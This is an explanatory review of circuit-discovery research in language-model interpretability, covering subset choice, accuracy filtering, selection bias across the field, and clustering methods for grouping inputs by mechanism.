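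The researchers reduced them to three edges that still scored 86.7%. These run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to a head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. Removing these edges from the circuits they had found lowered average accuracy to 52.3%. When they excluded these edges from the start, no search produced a circuit above 80%.

Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two reduced it to less than 32%. Ablating edges one at a time would therefore have missed their importance.

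The result changed again when the researchers split the task by name order. They could still find small, accurate circuits without the three edges, as long as they used separate circuits for ABBA and BABA sentences. The three edges seemed essential only when one circuit had to handle both orders. The choice of subset can therefore determine which components look essential, even if the model uses the same ones throughout.

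Narrowing a task may also increase the number of circuits that fit it, because each circuit has fewer requirements to satisfy. Loosening the objective had a similar effect in edge pruning, a method for finding circuits. When edge pruning had to preserve the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, any two of its circuits for indirect objects overlapped by at least 0.34. The lowest overlap fell to 0.064 when the method only had to get the task's answer right.

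Small networks trained on Boolean problems offer limited support for this idea. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports that simpler tasks led to a single causal pathway with increasingly redundant circuits, and that larger hidden layers led to more equivalent circuits. Inducing sparsity was only weakly associated with having a unique circuit.

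### What a real difference looks like

If circuit searches can find different circuits for the same mechanism, researchers also need to be able to tell when the mechanisms differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* includes a check on small transformers trained to follow two rules. The first token of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of those seven, ablating attention heads impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating MLP blocks did the reverse, which confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the model.

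The researchers then ran their usual search on these six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average and circuits for different rules by 0.211. Circuits had an accuracy of 0.999 on their own rule and 0.577 on the other, and the edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms this clearly separated, but they might miss subtler differences that could arise in an ordinary language model, where mechanisms may share many components.

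Sheng and Fu also report a difference that ablation supports. Some of their proofs require one logical rule, such as proving "p and q", and others combine rules, as in "(p and q) or r". In a sparse model, ablating the components found only in the circuits for combined proofs lowered accuracy on those proofs but had little effect on single-rule proofs. The model therefore needs extra components to combine rules, although the experiment does not show that it applies the individual rules differently.

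Low overlap between two circuits cannot by itself establish that the model computes differently on the two subsets, though overlap can be informative when tasks vary widely. Hanna and colleagues compared tasks that ranged from near-identical to unrelated, and found that node overlap explained 74% of the variance in transfer, meaning how well one task's circuit worked on another. But within a single Pythia model, overlap and transfer between frequency bands were nearly uncorrelated. All the bands belong to one task and nearly all the circuits transferred, so there was little variation for overlap to predict.

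Failed transfer is better evidence, if the drop in performance exceeds the noise. The sharp drop that Rai and colleagues found between questions about the first and eighth objects in a list is large enough to count, but the two groups of agreement templates are so far known to differ only in overlap. Transfer can also fail because a circuit is too small. In the 1.4B Pythia model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common bands, while circuits from the common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. On verb agreement, where rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Researchers can check whether size is the problem by enlarging the circuit that failed. If a moderately larger circuit from the same subset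 transfers, the cut-off probably caused the failure.

Successful transfer does not prove that two subsets use the same mechanism either. A large circuit may contain two mechanisms, as the circuits from mixed tasks did, and one component can do different things on different prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work by Franco and colleagues (2026) in which a head in the indirect-object circuit kept its general role across templates but carried different internal signals.

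## What does choosing tractable tasks leave unseen?

Comparing circuits from two subsets can only reveal mechanisms that the model uses on at least one of them, so it misses any that the model uses only on questions researchers have already discarded. If the discarded questions differ systematically from the rest, this creates a selection effect, where the way researchers choose a sample changes what they find. This can happen within a study, when researchers filter the inputs, and across the field, when most researchers pick the same kind of task.

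### What a filter for correct answers does to a mixture

For example, a model might answer 1,000 four-option questions, using mechanism A on 500 and mechanism B on the other 500. A is right 95% of the time and B 40%. Researchers who keep only the questions the model answered correctly would have 475 from A and 200 from B, which raises A's share from 50% to about 70% (475/675).

The average attribution scores shift accordingly. A connection that scores 0.10 on each of B's questions and 0 on A's averages 0.05 over the whole exam, but only 0.03 over the correct answers. An equally important connection for A rises from 0.05 to 0.07. With a cut-off of 0.04, the circuit from the full exam includes both connections, but the circuit from the filtered exam includes only A's. Filtering the test questions in the same way hides the loss of B's connection.

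The filter also keeps lucky guesses. The model's 40% on B could mean that it works out 100 answers and guesses on the other 400 questions, getting about 100 of those right by chance. Half of B's remaining examples would then be noise of the kind the filter was meant to remove.

Filtering by subject can have a larger effect. Suppose the model uses mechanism A in five subjects, where it scores 95%, and mechanism B in five others, where it scores 40%. Researchers who keep only the high-scoring subjects, as the Chinchilla study did, would miss B entirely. This happens only if the mechanisms divide by subject, which the Chinchilla study did not check.

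A filter for correct answers matters more when the model fails more often. Chen and colleagues kept only indirect-object sentences that the model completed correctly. GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name in only about 1% of all indirect-object sentences, so the filter probably had little effect on the circuits found in that model. On other tasks, the model fails much more often.

### Errors in closing parentheses

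A model can give a wrong answer even when it has the right mechanism. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied why language models put the wrong number of closing parentheses in code. All seven models tested have single tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses in a row, so the paper treats these as four sub-tasks. A prompt in the three-parenthesis sub-task ends in a line such as "print(str(str(231", and only the number, here 231, changes between prompts in the same sub-task.

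The table shows how often each model gave the right token. "No circuit" marks the combinations where the researchers could not search for a circuit.

| Model | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100% | 100% | 49% | 0%, no circuit |
| GPT-2 Medium | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0%, no circuit |
| GPT-2 Large | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0%, no circuit |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 100% | 0%, no circuit | 0%, no circuit |
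| Llama2-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1%, no circuit |
| CodeLlama-7B | 99% | 100% | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

The researchers converted the output of individual attention heads and MLP neurons directly into logits and checked whether the right token scored at least as high as the other three. They called a component's mechanism sound if it passed this check on at least 70% of the prompts in more than one sub-task. Requiring more than one sub-task matters because a head that always promotes ")" passes on every prompt in the first sub-task without counting anything.

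In CodeLlama-7B, 27 of the 1,024 heads reached 70% on exactly one sub-task, in most cases the single parenthesis. Only one head, in layer 30, reached 70% on all four, and it was right almost every time, whereas the full model averaged 96%. GPT-2 XL never got three parentheses right, yet one of its heads reached 70% on the first three sub-tasks.

A model can contain such a head and still fail, because the contributions of all its components to the logits add up. Suppose one reliable head adds 3 to the logit of the right token, while ten unreliable heads each add 0.5 to the logit of "))" on every prompt. When ")))" is right, "))" wins by 5 to 3. Doubling the reliable head's output would make ")))" win by 6 to 5. A researcher who studied only prompts that call for "))" would see all eleven heads raise the logit of the right token, and could not tell from this which one tracks the number of open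 parentheses.

Real components are less clear-cut than this. One neuron in CodeLlama favours ")" when its activation is negative and both ")))" and "))))" when it is positive, so it cannot support one of the longer tokens without also supporting the other. The researchers found that most components are similarly unselective.

They then multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four parentheses. The researchers strengthened the same heads on every sub-task, and accuracy on one and two parentheses stayed almost perfect, so the change did not simply make the model favour longer tokens. With up to 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100% on every sub-task, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses. The researchers conclude that the models have sound mechanisms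 but make errors when faulty ones overshadow them.

For comparison, they also searched for circuits by activation patching. They discarded prompts that the model got wrong, both when searching for circuits and when testing them. Because patching needs correct answers to start from, this left six of the 28 combinations without a circuit. In five of those six, strengthening heads that the model already had raised accuracy to about 100%. A researcher who concluded from the low accuracy that the model had no relevant components would have overlooked these heads.

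High accuracy did not guarantee a small circuit either. GPT-2 XL got one and two parentheses right every time, but its circuit for one parenthesis needed 10 heads and its circuit for two needed 8,179. These counts treat a head at each token position as separate, and the circuits keep all the MLP blocks.

The researchers warn that their synthetic prompts may exaggerate how well the method works. They also studied only components that affect the output directly, so they did not establish how the reliable heads get their information. The gains were smaller on arithmetic. Pythia-6.9B improved from 14% to 35% on multiplication and Llama3-8B from 82% to 84% on addition, while GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on addition. Interference therefore does not explain every failure, and some models may have no sound mechanism to strengthen.

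### What short answers and templates exclude

The parentheses study is itself narrow. It tests at most four parentheses because longer runs take several tokens, and its arithmetic experiment excludes Llama2 and CodeLlama because they split numbers into digits. Answers of more than one token are rare in circuit research generally. Among the ten published results that *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) lists as replication tasks, only the one on acronyms explicitly involves predicting several consecutive tokens. A logit difference at one position cannot show how a model plans a paragraph or recovers from a mistake made two sentences earlier.

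Limiting the length of the answer still allows some knowledge retrieval, because many facts fit into one token. For example, a model can complete a sentence about who owns Beats Music with "Apple". But algorithmic tasks exclude retrieval by design, and studies of it have produced less tidy results. A 2024 review by Rai and colleagues describes work by Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), who found that models recall facts through several distinct mechanisms. Each may be too weak on its own, but their contributions add up to the right answer. Circuits from tasks with a single known procedure would give little reason to expect mechanisms to combine in this way.

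The review also covers multi-step reasoning. Biran and colleagues (2024) studied questions that need two facts, where the answer to the first part is the subject of the second. Early layers handled the first step, but later layers often failed at the second, possibly because they lacked the mechanisms for it. Researchers who kept only correct answers would have been unlikely to find this. Dutta and colleagues (2024) had models reason about fictional categories in several written steps and found that the models seemed to use multiple pathways in parallel. Multi-step reasoning can therefore be studied, but these experiments still use questions with short, checkable answers.

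The restriction to fixed templates is easier to relax. *Beyond Patching* (2026) rewrites the prompts of eleven standard interpretability tasks, with five paraphrases per prompt, or fifteen for the indirect-object task. The paraphrases vary the vocabulary and sentence structure but keep the required next token the same. They can show whether a circuit depends on one wording, but only for behaviours covered by the eleven tasks.

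The hardest omission to detect is behaviour that nobody thought to name. Researchers start the search from a behaviour they have picked, so they never build a dataset for a computation that matches no familiar concept. The 2024 review similarly notes that researchers who test only for features they have thought of can miss those that do not match human intuition. Accuracy filters cannot help, because they only remove examples from an already defined task.

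### The same tasks across the field

If researchers across the field mostly choose tasks on which they expect to find a circuit, and publish mostly when they find one, the published circuits will look cleaner than a typical computation in the model. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) criticise circuit research on these grounds in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, under the heading "Streetlight Interpretability", a term Wang and colleagues had used for their own choice of indirect objects. They add that people define the tasks, and that a circuit may fit a task on average without fitting a single example. Three of the co-authors, Conmy, Miller and Nanda, have worked on such tasks themselves.

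Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the problem as a form of publication bias. They object to papers that rest on a few convincing examples and to methods evaluated mainly on toy models and tasks, because important phenomena may appear only in more realistic settings. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) likewise warns that the field's narrow scope may lead to cherry-picked achievements. Measuring this bias would require knowing how many searches failed, and researchers have little incentive to publish failures. An appendix to the parentheses study mentions one. In early trials, edge attribution patching and similar shortcuts did not find reasonably faithful circuits, although the task is about as simple and templated as those used to develop these methods. The paper gives no figures for these trials.

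Other critics are more concerned with usefulness. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which researchers explain why they changed direction, says that most existing techniques work poorly on today's important behaviours, which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of written reasoning. It recommends choosing tasks that give evidence of progress towards a larger goal. Even *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a blog post defending the field against objections, argues against studying only toy problems in the hope that someone else will apply the methods to something important.

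No survey seems to have counted how often circuit researchers study each task. The closest substitute is a table in the 2024 review by Rai and colleagues, which lists circuits for seven tasks: continuing a repeated sequence, indirect objects, Python docstrings, Greater-Than, gender bias, verb agreement and arithmetic. Researchers found four of these circuits in GPT-2 small and two in smaller models. Only the arithmetic circuit comes from a model with more than a billion parameters. The review calls the list incomplete and discusses the Chinchilla study separately, so these figures describe the best-known examples rather than the whole field. Four of the seven tasks are also among the ten replication tasks in *The Story is Not the Science*. That paper also includes open-ended questions, such as how a model detects sarcasm, which are very different from the tasks on either list.

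Papers that introduce new methods have continued to use the same few tasks:

- *PAHQ* (2025), which speeds up the search by using less precise numbers, took indirect objects, docstrings and Greater-Than from the paper by Conmy and colleagues.
- *Beyond Components* (2025) used indirect objects as its main test, and checked whether the method generalises on Greater-Than and a task about gendered pronouns.
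- *IBCircuit* (2026) focused on indirect objects and Greater-Than in GPT-2, so that it could compare its results fairly with earlier ones.

Comparability is a good reason for each paper to make this choice, but the choice makes it more likely that methods will improve only on a few narrow sets of inputs, as Mueller and colleagues warned. The evidence that this has happened is indirect. Methods do worse on the exam questions in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, but those questions may simply be harder.

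Task names can also make the evidence look broader than it is. *PAHQ* describes the docstring task as a test of whether a model can write appropriate documentation for a function, but the original version only requires the model to supply the name of the next argument.

### The case for simple tasks

Researchers need cases where they can tell whether a method works. Conmy and colleagues included two tiny transformers that a program had compiled from known algorithms, so they could check the search's results against the right answer. Researchers can't do this with ordinary language models, even on simple tasks. In the indirect-object task, they know in advance only the right name and one procedure for finding it, although *Beyond Components* gives "clear ground truth" as a reason for using the task. The model may use a different procedure, as Llama3-8B does for arithmetic.

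The alternative to choosing tasks would be to explain everything a model does. Researchers have managed this for small networks trained on a single problem, but in 2023 Conmy and colleagues considered it intractable for language models. This is a strong reason to study one behaviour at a time, but it doesn't justify picking the behaviours that look easiest, because a researcher could also pick them by importance or at random from a broad list.

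Another defence of choosing tractable tasks is that a circuit needs a behaviour to explain. Rai and colleagues, who ran the task-mixing experiment, write that studying circuits is only meaningful for behaviours that the model reliably exhibits. The usual reason is that a model that performs poorly may have no mechanism to find, which is often true. But GPT-2 XL got three parentheses wrong every time and still had a head that usually favoured the right token. When accuracy is low, the usual search will not work, and researchers need another method, such as examining components directly, to find out why the model fails.

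The argument justifies choosing a task the model performs reliably, but not discarding the model's errors on that task. A model with 80% accuracy exhibits the behaviour reliably enough to study, and researchers could study the 20% of examples it gets wrong to learn when another mechanism takes over.

### Circuits that recur across training and scale

Simple tasks would be more informative if the circuits found on them also appeared in other models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using the 154 checkpoints saved for each model during training. It covered four tasks: indirect objects, gendered pronouns, Greater-Than and verb agreement. For each checkpoint, the researchers used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

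Models of different sizes tended to learn each task after a similar amount of training text. In the indirect-object task, the heads that copy the right name emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the model learned the task. Individual heads did not always keep the same function. In the 160M model, one head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, but the model could still do the task.

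To check whether the algorithm survived such changes, the researchers measured how much each of its three steps relied on the expected kind of head:

score = (effect of ablating the expected heads) / (effect of ablating all heads that could influence that step).

If ablating the expected heads lowers the logit difference by 1.4, and ablating every head that could influence the step lowers it by 2, the score is 70%. Scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer. They stayed stable through training in models from 160M to 2.8B parameters. These results are good evidence that the same outline recurs even when different heads carry it out.

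The score was 50 to 70%, so other heads may contribute in ways that the algorithm does not describe. The circuits also differed between models. The 160M model's circuit had no heads dedicated to detecting duplicate names, while the circuits of larger models did. Some heads that lower the score of repeated words helped the Pythia models, whereas similar heads in GPT-2 small had worked against the right answer. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, and the correlation between model size and number of circuit components ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 across tasks.

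Tigges and colleagues chose the four tasks because they were simple enough for even the smaller models to do. This made the comparison possible but excluded every ability that only larger models have. They think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of solutions, would show different trends. All the models also came from one family, with the same architecture and training data.

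Even on simple tasks, different networks do not always develop the same circuit. The 2024 review by Rai and colleagues cites Zhong and colleagues (2024), who found that networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) from different random starting points can develop qualitatively different circuits. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) found similar variation on another mathematical task. So although a circuit for a simple task may carry over to a larger model of the same family, researchers have to check this for each task.

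## Can the model's own computation decide which inputs belong together?

Researchers usually choose inputs by properties they can see from outside the model, such as the subject of a question, its wording or whether the model got it right. Inputs grouped this way may not match the groups that the model processes with the same mechanism. Researchers could instead start with a broad pool and group the inputs by how the model processes them, so they would not have to guess in advance which inputs share a mechanism.

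### Grouping examples before the search

The standard search already produces the information that such a grouping needs. It scores every connection on every example, and the differences between examples disappear only when it averages the scores. Rai and colleagues, who ran the task-mixing and transfer experiments, therefore add a step before the averaging. They call the general approach data-driven circuit discovery (DCD) and their own version DCD-Cluster. It works as follows:

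1. Score every edge on each example with EAP-IG.
2. For each example, find the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring plus and minus signs. Mark these edges 1 and all others 0.
3. Compress each example's list of ones and zeros to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the examples differ most. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the full list has about a million entries.
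4. Sort the examples into *K* clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places *K* centres and assigns each example to the nearest one.
5. Find one circuit for each cluster in the usual way.

Suppose five edges score 0.60, −0.30, 0.095, 0.004 and 0.001 on one example. Their absolute values add up to 1. The two largest account for 90% of this total and the three largest for 99.5%, so the second step keeps three edges. Dropping the signs makes an edge that helps on one example and hurts on another look the same on both. Rai and colleagues report similar results without this step.

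To choose *K*, they used the gap statistic, which compares the clusters with clusters in random data:

gap(*K*) = average of log *W* for random data − log *W* for the real data.

*W* measures how widely the examples scatter around their cluster centres. It shrinks with every added cluster, even in data with no groups, so a drop is evidence of real groups only if it is larger than the drop in random data. The rule picks the smallest *K* at which adding another cluster brings no clear gain.

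They first tried this on pools of about 1,000 examples that mixed two to four tasks, depending on the model. The algorithm found seven clusters each in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 11 in Llama. Every cluster contained examples of only one task, although the algorithm had no task labels. In GPT-2, the circuits from the sequence clusters had high faithfulness on sequences and close to zero on almost all the indirect-object sentences, and the circuits from the indirect-object clusters showed the reverse pattern. When the researchers split the pool at random into groups of the same sizes, every circuit worked on both tasks, as expected from the task-mixing experiment.

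This test was easy because repeated lists of names look nothing like sentences about Mary and John. An algorithm that used only the text could probably have separated them too. Finding groups within a task is harder, and the gap statistic did badly at it. For pools with two or three variants of a task, it typically gave about 10 clusters, which split the examples of a single variant across clusters. Rai and colleagues therefore set *K* to the number of variants. The algorithm still had to group the examples, but it was given the correct number of groups, which researchers with a new dataset would not know.

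They looked most closely at the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit had transferred to the other, since these are the best candidates for different mechanisms. The clusters kept the two variants apart in all seven. All the examples for indirect objects and 87 to 99% of those for entity binding fell into a cluster made up mostly of their own variant, compared with 50% for random groups.

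The circuits from these clusters separated less clearly. In four of the seven pairs, one cluster's circuit worked on one variant and another cluster's circuit worked on the other. A fifth pair showed a weaker, one-sided version of this pattern. Random groups also produced a visible boundary in two of the seven pairs, so splitting the data, even randomly, creates some of the apparent structure. For the remaining 129 pairs, DCD-Cluster was not consistently better than random groups.

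### Clusters that do not match mechanisms

The clusters often agree with the transfer results. When the researchers asked Qwen about objects at eight positions in a list, one cluster contained almost only questions about the first position and another almost only questions about the last, while questions about the six middle positions were spread across the other clusters. Circuits had also transferred worst to questions about the last position.

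In other cases, the clusters split examples that seem to share a mechanism. In Llama, bare sums and sums phrased as questions always fell into separate clusters, yet the circuit for each worked almost perfectly on the other. The simplest sequences made up 199 of the 200 examples in their own cluster, although circuits for sequences transferred in every direction. Attribution scores evidently reflect differences in wording or difficulty that don't affect whether a circuit works. Similarly, bands of rare and common words had produced different edges in the Pythia models, but not circuits that worked differently.

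The clusters can also help explain a failed transfer. For entity binding in Qwen, some lists separate their items with commas and others with full stops. The circuit from the full-stop lists scored only 0.53 on the comma lists, where the comma circuit scored 1.10. The comma circuit also scored higher on the full-stop lists (1.07 against 0.45), so the search had probably found a poor circuit for the full-stop lists, and the failed transfer need not mean that the model handles the two kinds of list differently. Every cluster contained equal numbers of both kinds, and grouping them together may have been correct.

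Because of such mismatches, Rai and colleagues treat each cluster as a hypothesis about which examples share a mechanism. Researchers then have to test that hypothesis by running each cluster's circuit on the other clusters' examples.

### Tracing a circuit for a single prompt

Another approach is to find a complete circuit for each prompt and then compare the circuits. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) does this with ACC++, a method that needs only one run of the model per prompt. It uses no contrast prompts, so the researcher does not have to decide what to contrast each prompt with.

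The method explains why an attention head attends from one token to another. Let *x* be the residual stream vector at the token the head attends from, and *y* the vector at the token it attends to. Before normalisation, the head's attention score is

x · Ωy = Σₖ σₖ (x · uₖ)(vₖ · y),

where Ω is a matrix of fixed weights that belongs to the head. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into pairs of directions *uₖ* and *vₖ*, each with a strength σₖ. The score is high when *x* points along one of the *u* directions and *y* along its partner. Since both vectors are sums of the outputs of earlier components, researchers can calculate how much each component contributes along each direction. Franco and colleagues call such a contribution a signal.

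The tracing then proceeds in four steps:

1. Start with the components that directly raise the logit of the right answer.
2. For each attention head among them, rank all the possible signals by their estimated effect on where the head attends.
3. Remove signals from the top of the ranking until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit.
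4. Repeat the procedure for the heads that sent those signals, and so on back through the model.

For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, the average circuit had 85 nodes and 154 edges. An earlier version of the method, which ranked components and directions separately, gave 639 edges.

Franco and colleagues generated 3,000 indirect-object sentences, 100 for each combination of 15 templates and two name orders, and traced a circuit for every sentence the model completed correctly. They measured the distance between two circuits as one minus their overlap, counting an edge as shared only if it used the same direction in both circuits. They then built a tree by repeatedly merging the closest groups, and cut it at a chosen height to get clusters.

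The same sentences fell into different groups in each of the three models. GPT-2 small had one cluster for ABBA sentences, in which the indirect object comes first, and one for BABA sentences, with no clear subdivision by wording. Pythia-160M had many small clusters that followed the wording and reflected name order very little. In Gemma-2 2B, several clusters contained both name orders and a mix of wordings. Wang and colleagues had suspected that each of their templates used a slightly different circuit in GPT-2 small. On this evidence, name order matters more in that model, and their suspicion fits Pythia-160M better. Dividing the task by template would therefore separate the main groups in Pythia-160M but miss those in GPT-2 small.

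### What separates the clusters

The signals give some idea of why GPT-2 treats the two name orders differently. In both orders, head 9 of layer 9 copies the right name to the output, but it finds the name by different cues. One BABA sentence reads "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that the researchers describe as "second item in a parallel pair". An earlier head writes a matching signal at the final "to", and the copying head attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. In an ABBA sentence, the right name comes first, so this cue would point to the wrong name. The copying head instead receives more general signals about repeated or parallel structure.

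Whether these are two mechanisms depends on the level of detail. Rai and colleagues found a circuit for each order in GPT-2 small by ablating edges directly. On ABBA sentences, the BABA circuit scored 0.93, slightly above the ABBA circuit's 0.87. On BABA sentences, the ABBA circuit scored only 0.54, compared with 0.94 for the BABA circuit. One set of edges can therefore serve both orders, possibly because keeping an edge for one signal also preserves any other signal that passes along it.

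Some of the clusters in Pythia reflect a smaller difference. The researchers compared typical circuits for sentences where the pair are "working at the store" and sentences where they are "commuting to the station". The circuits were very similar, but the second wording contains an extra "to", and a head in layer 4 also distinguishes the second "to" from the first. The model finds the name in much the same way in both clusters, with an added step in the second to resolve the ambiguity.

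Whether translations of the sentences share a circuit also depends on the level of detail. Franco and colleagues wrote 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced them in mGPT, a multilingual model. Most of the heads and MLP blocks were the same in all four languages, so a list of components would suggest one shared circuit. When they compared signals, the prompts separated first by name order and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits (correlations of 0.83 and 0.88 for two measures of relatedness), but four languages give only six pairs to compare.

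In the English sentences too, the clusters matched the templates and name orders more closely as the researchers moved from nodes to edges to signals. The closer match shows that the signals reflect these categories, but because researchers defined the categories, it cannot show that they matter most in the model's computation. The clusters in Gemma match neither the templates nor the name orders, and may follow a distinction that nobody has labelled yet.

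### Limits of single-prompt circuits

ACC++ explains attention but not the MLP blocks. It can show that an MLP block sent a signal, but not what caused the block to send it. This matters more for arithmetic, where MLP blocks produce the answer, than for copying a name. ACC++ also chooses which signals to include by testing where a head attends, not whether the model still gives the right answer. In a separate check, Franco and colleagues removed some of the signals, and the model's performance often changed measurably.

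The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the signals themselves. For each signal, one language model read the 40 passages where the signal was strongest and wrote a short description. A second model then judged whether the description fitted 20 of those passages and 20 random ones. Franco and colleagues counted a signal as interpretable if the second model accepted the strong passages reliably more often than the random ones. They found that 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The second model's median accuracy was only 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The test was also lenient, because the 20 strong passages were among those used to write the description. Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive rather than conclusive.

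Anthropic's attribution graphs, from 2025, also explain one prompt at a time, but they describe a replacement for the original model. Researchers train networks called cross-layer transcoders to represent the model's activations as features, then trace the connections between features in the resulting replacement model. The explanation is therefore accurate only to the extent that the replacement matches the original. Franco and colleagues also point to evidence that methods based on learned features can be unstable. They work with the original model's own weights instead, but leave the MLP blocks unexplained.

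They traced a prompt from the work on attribution graphs, "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", in Gemma-2 2B. In their account, an MLP block in layer 17 adds a signal to the final word that makes a head in layer 18 look for geographic associations. The head attends to "Dallas" and moves "Austin" to the end of the prompt. This describes how Gemma completed one sentence. To claim that Gemma finds state capitals this way in general, researchers would have to trace many such sentences and decide which circuits count as the same, so they would still have to choose a subset.

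### Finding behaviours in ordinary text

DCD-Cluster and ACC++ start from prompts that researchers wrote for tasks they had already named. Clustering can also start from ordinary text, and researchers can then use the resulting groups to identify possible behaviours.

The idea comes from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* by Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), who wanted to explain why the average error of language models falls smoothly as the models grow, although particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. They proposed that models learn separate units of knowledge or skill, called quanta, starting with the most frequently useful. If the *k*-th quantum helps with a share of all predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant, then a model that has learned the first *n* quanta has a remaining avoidable error proportional to n^−α. On this account, the error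 falls smoothly because it averages over thousands of quanta, even though the model learns each one suddenly.

If this is right, text has natural subsets, each made up of the words that a model predicts with the same quantum. Michaud and colleagues looked for these subsets with gradients. For each predicted token, they calculated how a small change in every weight of the model would affect the error. They reasoned that two predictions that rely on the same part of the model should have similar gradients. They measured the similarity of two gradients by the angle between them:

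similarity = 1 − angle/180°.

Two gradients score 1 if they point the same way, 0.5 if they are perpendicular and 0 if they point in opposite directions. The spectral clustering algorithm then sorted the tokens into groups with similar gradients.

Michaud and colleagues applied this to 10,000 tokens in the smallest Pythia model, the same 70-million-parameter model used in the study of word frequency. Many of the 400 clusters made sense. In one, the model continued numbered sequences, and the next number differed between examples. In most clusters, however, the predicted token was always the same. They inspected these clusters by hand and found that the examples usually shared a reason for the prediction too, but they gave no count.

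They also checked whether cluster sizes followed the predicted pattern. On a logarithmic plot of cluster size against rank, the slope was −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but does little to confirm it.

The method assumes that each prediction depends on a single quantum, an assumption the researchers call "likely unrealistic". When they compared Pythia models of different sizes, predictions of most tokens improved at several sizes rather than at one, which suggests that several quanta contribute to them. A token whose prediction depends on both grammar and knowledge of physics could belong to two groups, but the algorithm puts it in one. The researchers also acknowledge that learning may be gradual, in which case there would be no separate quanta to find.

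### From clusters of text to circuits

Michaud and colleagues said their clusters were examples of skills and did not explain how the model carries them out. To supply that explanation, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, found a circuit for each cluster. Their circuits consist of sparse autoencoder features and error terms for what the features don't capture.

They first tested these circuits on verb agreement, and the results suggested that grammatical categories can be the wrong way to divide a task. Linguists distinguish sentences in which a relative clause separates the subject from the verb ("The athlete that the managers like") from those in which a prepositional phrase does ("The secretaries near the cars"). But the circuits for these two constructions shared over 85% of their features in both Pythia-70M and Gemma-2 2B. Both circuits had less in common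 with the circuit for sentences in which the verb directly follows the subject.

For ordinary text, Marks and colleagues used Pythia-70M and proceeded as follows:

1. Collect tokens from a large body of text that the model predicts correctly and with confidence.
2. Discard a token if the same pair of words, the token and the one before it, has already occurred in the passage. The model can often predict such a token just by copying, and these cases would otherwise be very common.
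3. Describe each remaining prediction by a list of numbers taken from inside the model. The researchers tried activations, estimated effects of components, and gradients.
4. Cluster the predictions.
5. Find a feature circuit for each cluster by estimating how much the error would rise if each feature were set to zero.

The process produced thousands of circuits without anyone naming a task. In one cluster, the model predicts "to" before a verb, which few researchers would have thought of as a task worth studying. In another, it continues a numbered series such as "Step 1", "Step 2", "Step 3".

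The circuits showed more than one mechanism in each of these two clusters, though each cluster had looked as if it contained only one. In the "to" cluster, some features respond to words that an infinitive can follow directly, as in "They were excited to". Others respond to an object in between, as in "They asked us to". The two groups of features affect the output separately. In the numbered series cluster, some features represent the general idea of the next item, while others respond only to a particular number that followed the same word earlier.

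The clustering had therefore grouped predictions with the same kind of output, and averaging within each cluster again merged the different mechanisms that produced it. Marks and colleagues discovered this by reading the features in the circuits. They could then have split the cluster for "to" by hand, but only because someone had examined it. They published the full collection of circuits without labels and call evaluating the clusters an important open problem, so nobody knows how many other clusters contain several mechanisms.

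### What researchers still decide

None of these methods removes the researcher's choices. The table shows where they remain.

| Method | Pool of inputs | Basis for grouping | Number of groups | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCD-Cluster | Prompts for four named tasks | Edges with high attribution scores | A statistical rule across tasks, fixed in advance within a task | Known tasks and variants |
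| Franco and colleagues | Correctly completed indirect-object sentences | Signals between components | Height at which researchers cut the tree | Known templates, plus language models for the signals |
| Michaud and colleagues | Confident, correct predictions in ordinary text | Gradients | 400 in the main examples | Researchers who read the clusters |
| Marks and colleagues | The same, without repeated word pairs | Activations, effects or gradients | Thousands in total | Researchers, for a few clusters |

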